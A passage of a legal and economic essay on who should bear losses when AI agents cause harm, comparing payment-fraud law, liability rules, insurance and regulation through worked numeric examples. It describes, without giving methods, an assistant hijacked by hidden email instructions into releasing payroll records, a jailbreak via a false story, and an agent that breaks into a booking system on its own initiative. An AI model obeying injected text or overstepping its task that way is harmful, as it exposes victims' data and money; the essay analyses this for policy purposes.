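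There is a reasonable argument for letting businesses make such bargains. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that a provider can't anticipate how its customers will use an agent, so it may refuse to accept a risk it can't measure. They draw on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that parties can allocate risks by contract once the law makes clear who is liable by default. But a small company that clicks "I agree" has hardly bargained, and it can't easily test how often the model follows instructions from outsiders.

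The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void contractual limits on claims under the bill and any clause that makes another business indemnify a frontier developer for liability under it. Courts would divide the loss between the businesses based on what each contributed to the harm and how much it knew about the model's behaviour. But the ban on indemnities protects businesses only against frontier developers, so a software vendor that built an assistant on someone else's model could still require the payroll company to indemnify it.

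None of these contracts binds the 40,000 victims, because a contract can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. Despite the cap and the arbitration clause, they can sue either business in court for the full amount the law allows. The contracts only determine which business bears the cost afterwards. A user who loses his own money is in a weaker position, because he probably accepted the terms.

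### The rule for forged payment orders

Banks have long dealt with instructions that look genuine but aren't. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, covers wire transfers and other business payments. Under its rules, who bears the loss from a forged order depends mainly on whether the bank used a sensible method of checking the order.

Under New York's version, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), an order binds the customer if he authorised it. An unauthorised order still binds him if he and the bank had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. A judge decides what is reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of his usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks do.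 A customer who turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in a record to be bound by a weaker one bears the loss if the bank follows that one.

In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a Maine builder's account. The bank's software had marked the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warning, and a federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the customer had declined a system that required a second employee to approve each transfer. It lost $440,000 to a thief and could not recover the money from the bank.

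The approval step missing at the payroll company resembles the second employee's approval in *Choice Escrow*. If a similar rule governed AI agents, a developer that had offered the step and kept a record of the company's refusal would owe the company nothing. Of the two, the developer would bear the loss if it had never offered a reasonable safeguard. Article 4A also prevents banks from contracting out of most of these rules, whereas AI developers can now set their own rules by contract. Article 4A would have counted against Bankr in the Grok theft if Bankr had been a bank, because treating a public post as an order to pay is hardly a reasonable procedure.

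The comparison is limited because a bank's procedure mainly checks who sent an order, and a hijacked agent passes that check by using its owner's real credentials. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers the law fairly settled between users and banks. A user who gives an agent his credentials generally bears the consequences, unless he had told the bank that the agent's authority had ended or the bank broke its own procedures. Goodwin considers the law less settled between the user and the company that provides the agent. One of its examples is an agent that books a connecting flight within the user's stated limits but leaves him only an hour to clear customs and recheck his bags.

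British law offers another model for cases where a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers deceived this way, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests that these rules may indicate how regulators would treat fraud carried out through agents. A payment made by a hijacked agent is more like one made by a deceived payer than one made with a forged signature. Splitting the loss equally avoids arguments about fault, but a careful bank pays as much as a careless one.

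### What the logs can prove

All these rules depend on knowing why the agent acted. FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* describes how each party to a bad purchase can have a plausible story. For instance, the platform may say the agent stayed within its settings, while the user says he never gave it that authority. Yao proposes that courts rely on the agent's log to settle such disputes, but the relevant records are usually in several places.

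| Case | Records that would show the cause | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | An ordinary request from the clerk, hidden instructions in an email, then the release of the records | The payroll company and its email provider; the developer may have what the model read and wrote |
| Jailbreak | The false story in the user's own messages, and any alerts from the safeguards | The developer |
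| Stripped model | The altered parameters and the user's orders to extort money | The user, unless the police seize his computer |
| Loose instruction | A broad request, no instructions from outsiders, and a break-in the agent chose as a means | The user and whoever runs the agent; the booking system's owner has the traces of the break-in |

A hijacking is also easy to fake. A user who wants his agent to steal something could send himself an email with hidden instructions and blame an unknown attacker. The agent's log would look the same whoever sent the email, so investigators would need the email provider's records to trace it. They should also be wary of the agent's explanation of its actions, since a model can produce a convincing account that is wrong.

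Finding hidden text in an email doesn't prove that the text caused the theft. An expert could test this by running the same agent many times on the same inbox, with and without the text. If the agent released the records in 40 of 100 runs with the text and in none without it, the hijacking would be hard to dispute. If it released them about as often without the text as with it, the fault would lie in the agent or its instructions. The test requires the same model version, settings and permissions. The developer may have retired the model by the time of trial, and the deployer may be the only party that knows what the permissions were.

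Records can disappear too. Anthropic's terms require it to destroy a customer's confidential information promptly on request, with exceptions for legal duties and backups. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required it to delete most customer content within 30 days of the contract's end. Such clauses protect privacy, for example by limiting how long the payroll victims' wage details stay on another company's servers. But they may also lead the developer to delete its copy of the evidence before anyone knows there has been a theft.

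Once a business can reasonably expect a lawsuit, American law requires it to keep relevant records. But under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the business meant to deprive the other side of them, and routine deletion usually doesn't show that intent. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* advises businesses to agree beforehand on who keeps the record of an agent's decisions. Visa already requires providers of AI payment agents to verify the user's instruction and preserve the details of each transaction, according to Goodwin.

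The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would make frontier developers keep logs of their models' behaviour, test results and incident reports for at least six years. Unlike the federal rules, it would let a court hold missing records against a developer even if it hadn't meant to hide anything. The bill puts no such duty on deployers, so the company in the payroll case could still delete the records of who gave its assistant permission to send mail and whether anyone had proposed an approval step.

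## How each rule changes spending on safety

A payroll company has much more reason to spend money on preventing a theft if it expects to pay for the loss itself than if it expects the developer to pay. Economists who study tort law judge liability rules largely by how they change these incentives.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of efforts to avoid them. One way is to charge the loss to the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. A court that does this needn't work out how much care was worth taking, because it leaves that decision to the party bearing the loss. The economist Steven Shavell modelled such decisions in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and later work. In his model, each party takes care if care costs less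 than it saves in expected payments.

### The payroll case in numbers

Suppose a developer supplies its model to one very large payroll company, the deployer. The developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions better, and the deployer can add an approval step. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
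| Nobody | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Developer only | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Deployer only | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The deployer is the cheapest cost avoider, because it can spend 1 to reduce the loss by 5. But the total cost is lowest when both parties take care.

If only the attacker is liable and nobody can find him, neither business expects to pay damages, so neither takes care, and the total of safety spending and expected harm is 12. If the developer alone is strictly liable, the deployer has no reason to spend 1 on safety. The developer can do nothing and pay 12 in damages, or spend 3 on safety and pay 6, so it takes care and the total is 9. If the deployer alone is strictly liable, it spends 1 on safety to reduce the damages it expects to pay from 12 to 7. The developer spends nothing, and the total is 8.

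On these figures, splitting the loss equally doesn't get both businesses to take care. The deployer takes care whatever the developer does. The developer could then spend 3 to reduce the loss from 7 to 3, but half of that saving would go to the deployer. The developer would save itself only 2, so it doesn't take care, and the total is again 8. No other fixed split gets both to take care, because the developer would have to bear at least three-quarters of the loss and the deployer at least a third, which add up to more than the whole.

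An accurate negligence rule does better because a business can avoid liability for the victims' entire loss by taking care. The developer would pay 7 if it alone were careless, so it spends 3 on care. The deployer would pay 6 if it alone were careless, so it spends 1. Spending on care and the remaining loss of 3 total 7, but the victims bear that loss.

This result depends on the victims being able to prove carelessness, which is easy for a missing approval step but not for poor training. If victims could prove breach only 40% of the time, the developer would expect to pay 40% of 7, or 2.8, and would skip care that costs 3. At 70% it would expect to pay 4.9 and would take care. The break-even point is about 43%, so a rule that makes breach easier to prove, such as Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, can improve safety as well as compensation. But if courts make the developer pay only for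 the extra loss of 4 that its carelessness caused, it would expect to pay 2.8 even at 70%, and would skip the care.

Under a combined rule, the developer is strictly liable unless the deployer was careless, in which case the deployer pays. No one has to prove what the developer did. The deployer takes care to avoid paying. The developer then faces a loss of 7 if it takes no care, or 3 if it does, so it spends the 3.

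| Rule | Developer's cost | Deployer's cost | Victims' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untraceable attacker alone liable | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Developer strictly liable | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Deployer strictly liable | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Loss split equally | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| Accurate negligence rule | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Negligence, developer's breach proved 40% of the time | 2.8 | 1 | 4.2 | 8 |
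| Developer strictly liable unless deployer careless | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The combined rule compensates victims in full, and the court has to judge only the deployer's conduct. But it makes even a careful developer pay for harm, and one can object that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models.

Scholars disagree about which business should bear primary responsibility. Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear it, with a share for deployers whose choices contribute to the harm. On the figures above, a court that could hold only one business liable would do better to choose the deployer. Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The second consideration matters most in the stripped-model case. The extortionist could have prevented the harm at no cost by not extorting anyone, but the threat of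 damages doesn't deter someone who can't pay them. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about terrorists.

### When a contract can fix the rule

The two businesses could bargain their way to the best outcome under any rule that makes them bear the whole loss between them. If the deployer alone is liable, better training would save it 4 and cost the developer 3. The deployer could pay 3.5 extra for the safer model, leaving each business 0.5 better off. If the developer alone is liable, it could offer a discount of 2 to a deployer that adds the approval step. The total is 7 in both cases. If only the missing attacker is liable, the businesses have nothing to bargain over, because strangers bear the loss.

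The first bargain works only if the deployer can check what it is buying. A developer whose training nobody can inspect could take the 3.5 and spend nothing. A deployer that suspects this won't pay extra, and the total stays at 8. The businesses could agree to share losses instead. But if neither can observe the other's care, they face the same problem as the court, because no fixed split gives both enough reason to take care.

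When only the developer's care is hidden, a better contract has the developer cover every loss as long as the deployer keeps the approval step, which the assistant's logs can confirm. The developer then has its own reason to spend 3 to save 4. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms instead leave most of the cost of a hijacking with the customer. That gives the customer a strong reason to limit its assistant's permissions, but does little to make the developer improve its training unless customers can tell which models are safer. Independent tests like the hijacking competition help because they reveal some of the developer's care, so customers can compare models before buying.

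### How much activity, and how much money

So far the businesses have chosen only how carefully to run the assistant. They also choose whether to run it and how many mailboxes to connect to it, which economists call the activity level. Suppose the assistant is worth 6 a year to the two businesses together. Under the accurate negligence rule they spend 4 on care and gain 2, so they keep running it. The victims still lose 3, which is more than the businesses gain. If the businesses had to pay for that loss too, their costs would be 7 and they would switch the assistant off.

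Weil uses this argument against negligence. He says courts in negligence cases look for a precaution the developer failed to take, so they can't hold a developer liable when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there at all.

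Ramakrishnan's reply is persuasive for a single major decision, such as releasing a model that its developer can't control, but weaker for small decisions that add up. He concedes that few judges would let a jury find a lorry driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route, even though the extra miles endanger pedestrians. A payroll company's decision to connect one more mailbox looks much more like the driver's choice of route.

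The model also assumes that liable businesses can pay. If the deployer alone were strictly liable but could pay only 15% of any judgment, taking care would save it 15% of 5, or 0.75, so it wouldn't spend the 1 that care costs. Under an accurate negligence rule, the same deployer would expect to pay 15% of 12, or 1.8, if it were careless and nothing if it were careful, so it would take care. Negligence gives a nearly insolvent business more reason to take care than strict liability does, because a careful business owes nothing.

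Ramakrishnan makes this argument about catastrophes. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage. A $10 million basic safety programme would halve the risk to 1%, a $50 million one would cut it to 0.5%, and a $200 million one to 0.1%. A strictly liable developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so each percentage point of risk costs it $50 million. The basic programme is cheapest, at $60 million including expected liability, compared with $75 million for the middle one. If courts treated the middle programme as reasonable care, a negligence rule would make the developer choose it, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing.

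The $200 million programme is by far the best for society, since it removes $3.8 billion of expected damage. But on his figures, though he doesn't point this out, the developer will never choose it for financial reasons, because its expected liability is only $100 million even if it takes no precautions. If courts required that programme, the developer would choose the basic one instead and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks, in the hope of earning enough to survive.

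### Reasons not to look for danger

The earlier example also illustrates Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing. The developer skips care because victims can prove its breach only 40% of the time. Suppose a cheap test would reveal exactly how attackers can fool its model, and the written results would raise the victims' chance of proving breach to 70%. If the developer ran the test, it would then find it worthwhile to take care, at a cost of 3. Without the test, it expects to pay 2.8. Skipping the test therefore saves the developer 0.2, and the victims lose an extra 1.2.

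Test results can also show that the company knew of a danger, which makes punitive damages possible. Chemical and car makers have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because society relies so heavily on developers to find out what their models can do.

Liability can affect how a developer releases a model. A developer's logs can show that an attacker used a model it hosts, but victims will often struggle to prove which model the attacker used if the developer published the parameters. Both strict liability and negligence therefore give developers a reason to publish the parameters, which is the riskier form of release. Under negligence, though, a jury could hold that choice against the developer.

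Others see documentation as a protection. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. Both positions can be right, because they apply to different developers. A developer that will take care anyway wants a record of it, in case a court wrongly suspects it of carelessness. But the law needs to change the behaviour of developers that might not take care, and they have a reason to avoid creating a record.

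Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to reduce the temptation to stay ignorant. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and report it, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for not having hired them. Developers and directors would then pay more for staying ignorant, but only after somebody had been hurt and had won in court.

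### Insurance

Liability insurance replaces an uncertain bill with a premium, so its effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the deployer alone is liable. An insurer that can check for the approval step might charge 12 without it and 7 with it, and the deployer would add the step to save 5 on the premium. An insurer that can't check has to charge the same premium either way, so a fully insured deployer has no financial reason to add the step. The insurer can restore the incentive by making the deployer pay more than a fifth of each loss.

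Weil, Pistillo and colleagues hope insurers will tie premiums to safety standards. The compulsory insurance that Weil favours would also help when a liable company is insolvent, since victims could collect from the insurer. But a business buys liability insurance only if it fears liability. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI criticises the draft for suggesting that insurance without liability would make companies bear the costs they cause.

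Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes a precedent for insurers improving security. It says insurers grew nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s because they couldn't assess the risk, and that precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, became standard as a result. But Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argues in *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) that insurers have done little to strengthen security overall, partly because they lack good data on which precautions work. Insurers have even less data on AI agents.

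In 2026 many American insurers responded to this uncertainty by withdrawing coverage for AI. That January, Verisk, whose standard forms many of them use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover businesses for injuries to other people and damage to other people's property. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses had not checked whether they were still covered. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to figures from The Information that Allen (2026) cites in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

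If the payroll company has plenty of money, losing its cover to an exclusion may make it more careful, because it then bears the whole loss. If it doesn't, the exclusion mainly reduces what the 40,000 victims can collect. The wording of exclusions will also cause disputes. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects fights over coverage, now that AI is used in nearly every part of commercial life. The payroll theft, for example, could count as an excluded AI loss, an ordinary theft by email, or both.

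A company would more naturally claim for stolen records under a cyber policy. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers are working out whether an autonomous AI system fits their traditional definition of an attacker. That question is easier to answer in the payroll case, where a human criminal wrote the email, than in the loose-instruction case, where only the agent attacked anything.

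Some insurers, mostly in Britain, are doing the opposite. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes them as replacing implied cover for AI with explicit wording. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, following its rival Beazley. Cover for intellectual property disputes would not help the payroll company, but clear wording at least lets a business know which risks it still bears.

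The Financial Times reported in October that insurers were preparing for claims worth millions of dollars over AI agents that had escaped control. According to Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), which relayed the report, people in the industry increasingly feared that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei might be held responsible for what their models did. Claims against executives would fall under a separate policy, directors' and officers' insurance.

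The largest risks may be uninsurable. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, and that its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Smaller losses can also be hard to insure if they happen together. An insurer can easily cover 1,000 payroll companies against independent thefts of $10 million each, but if all 1,000 use the same model, one new way of fooling it could lead to thefts from all of them at once and cost $10 billion.

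Insurance also affects whether strict liability is worth its cost. In an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld points out that many injured people already have health insurance or other cover. Making companies insure the same injuries again raises prices, and he argues that this could leave people worse off even if strict liability made AI somewhat safer. The argument is strong for a patient whose insurer already pays the hospital bills, but much weaker for someone who loses $250 because of a leaked wage record, since few people insure against that.

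### Whether liability has made products safer

Liability for AI is too new to have much of a record, so the evidence comes from other industries, and some of the clearest is from payment cards. When customers disputed cash-machine withdrawals, American banks generally had to refund them or prove that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) reports that British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. The paper suggests that bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. The two countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison proves little by itself.

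In October 2015 the American card networks made shops without chip readers bear the cost of counterfeit cards. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had installed the readers was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Visa had an interest in the change, and its figure leaves out fraud that moved online. But the episode closely fits the argument for charging deployers, because the shops controlled a specific precaution, anyone could see whether they had taken it, and many took it once they faced the loss.

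Software offers little direct evidence of how liability affects spending on safety, because vendors' licences have usually disclaimed liability, but there is better evidence on the effect of publicity. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure of a security flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports from 2002 to 2009 to compare American states before and after they required companies to tell people about stolen data. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average, a small effect that came from requiring disclosure rather than from awarding damages.

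Lawsuits over stolen data may reward the wrong precautions. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014), by Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, examined more than 230 federal cases. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and six times lower when the company had offered them free credit monitoring. If the offers prevented lawsuits, which the study doesn't prove, a company could reduce its legal risk by offering monitoring after a theft, without doing anything to prevent the next one.

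Evidence on consumer products gives less support to liability. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) reviewed studies of several widely sold products, including cars and small aircraft, and found little sign that liability had made them safer. It argues that this is because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators already set safety standards. Both pressures are weaker in the payroll case, because the people who bear the loss didn't choose the assistant and no agency had to approve it.

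*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found a case where manufacturers' liability seems to have made accidents more likely. Since 1994, American law has protected makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. The paper compared planes just below that age with planes just above it. Accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they couldn't expect compensation from it. This matches the model, where a strictly liable developer takes care and its customer stops. The effect could be larger with AI agents, because a careless payroll company mostly risks other people's money rather than its own safety, as a pilot does.

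Ramakrishnan cites research finding that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputation than through the money they have to pay. He also cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls by uncovering defects. These findings are a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, because negligence requires someone to investigate what the developer did. They also suggest that settling a lawsuit confidentially removes much of its value to people outside the case.

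The case for making deployers pay is better supported than the case for relying on damages to change how developers train their models. Like the chip reader, the approval step is cheap and easy to check. No study described here tests a precaution as hard to observe as training a language model.

### Lawsuits or rules in advance

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on lawsuits. Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules, Stanciuc reports. The advantages of this approach are that nobody in government has to know in advance which precautions are worthwhile, and each company can fit its precautions to its own risks. Calo told Axios that negligence law could push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

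Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. AI developers know far more about the risks than any regulator, which favours liability. But the worst harms would bankrupt them, and people who have each lost $250 rarely sue by themselves.

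Shavell's first consideration also favours liability less than it seems to, because developers' superior knowledge helps nobody if lawsuits discourage them from acquiring more of it. That is Ramakrishnan's main reason for wanting regulation as well. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says they are emerging, and that the law should require developers to investigate risks and should empower independent experts or officials to check that they do. Weil still wants liability at the centre of AI policy, but he concedes in a post for LawAI that it can't supply public goods. Safety research benefits every developer, including those that didn't pay for it, so even a fully liable developer will do too little of it.

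The administration itself does not rely only on lawsuits. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. Some developers want stricter rules. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A large company can afford such checks more easily than a new competitor can, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in supporting them.

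California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their models' risks and the safeguards they use. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, contrast it with a bill he had vetoed a year earlier, which focused on making developers liable for harm. The new law caps fines at $1 million per violation. Care costs the developer $3 million in the worked example, so a fine alone would rarely make skipping a safeguard unprofitable. The reports could still matter, because they would give customers and victims' lawyers information that developers might otherwise withhold.

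A regulator could also require an approval step for any assistant that can release thousands of people's records. That rule would apply even to companies too poor to be deterred by a lawsuit, and it wouldn't depend on the victims suing. Detailed rules for how developers train their models would be much harder to write, because attackers would soon find methods that the rules didn't anticipate. A requirement that developers let outsiders attack their models and publish the results would stay useful longer, and it would let a payroll company see how well the model it was paying for resists attacks.
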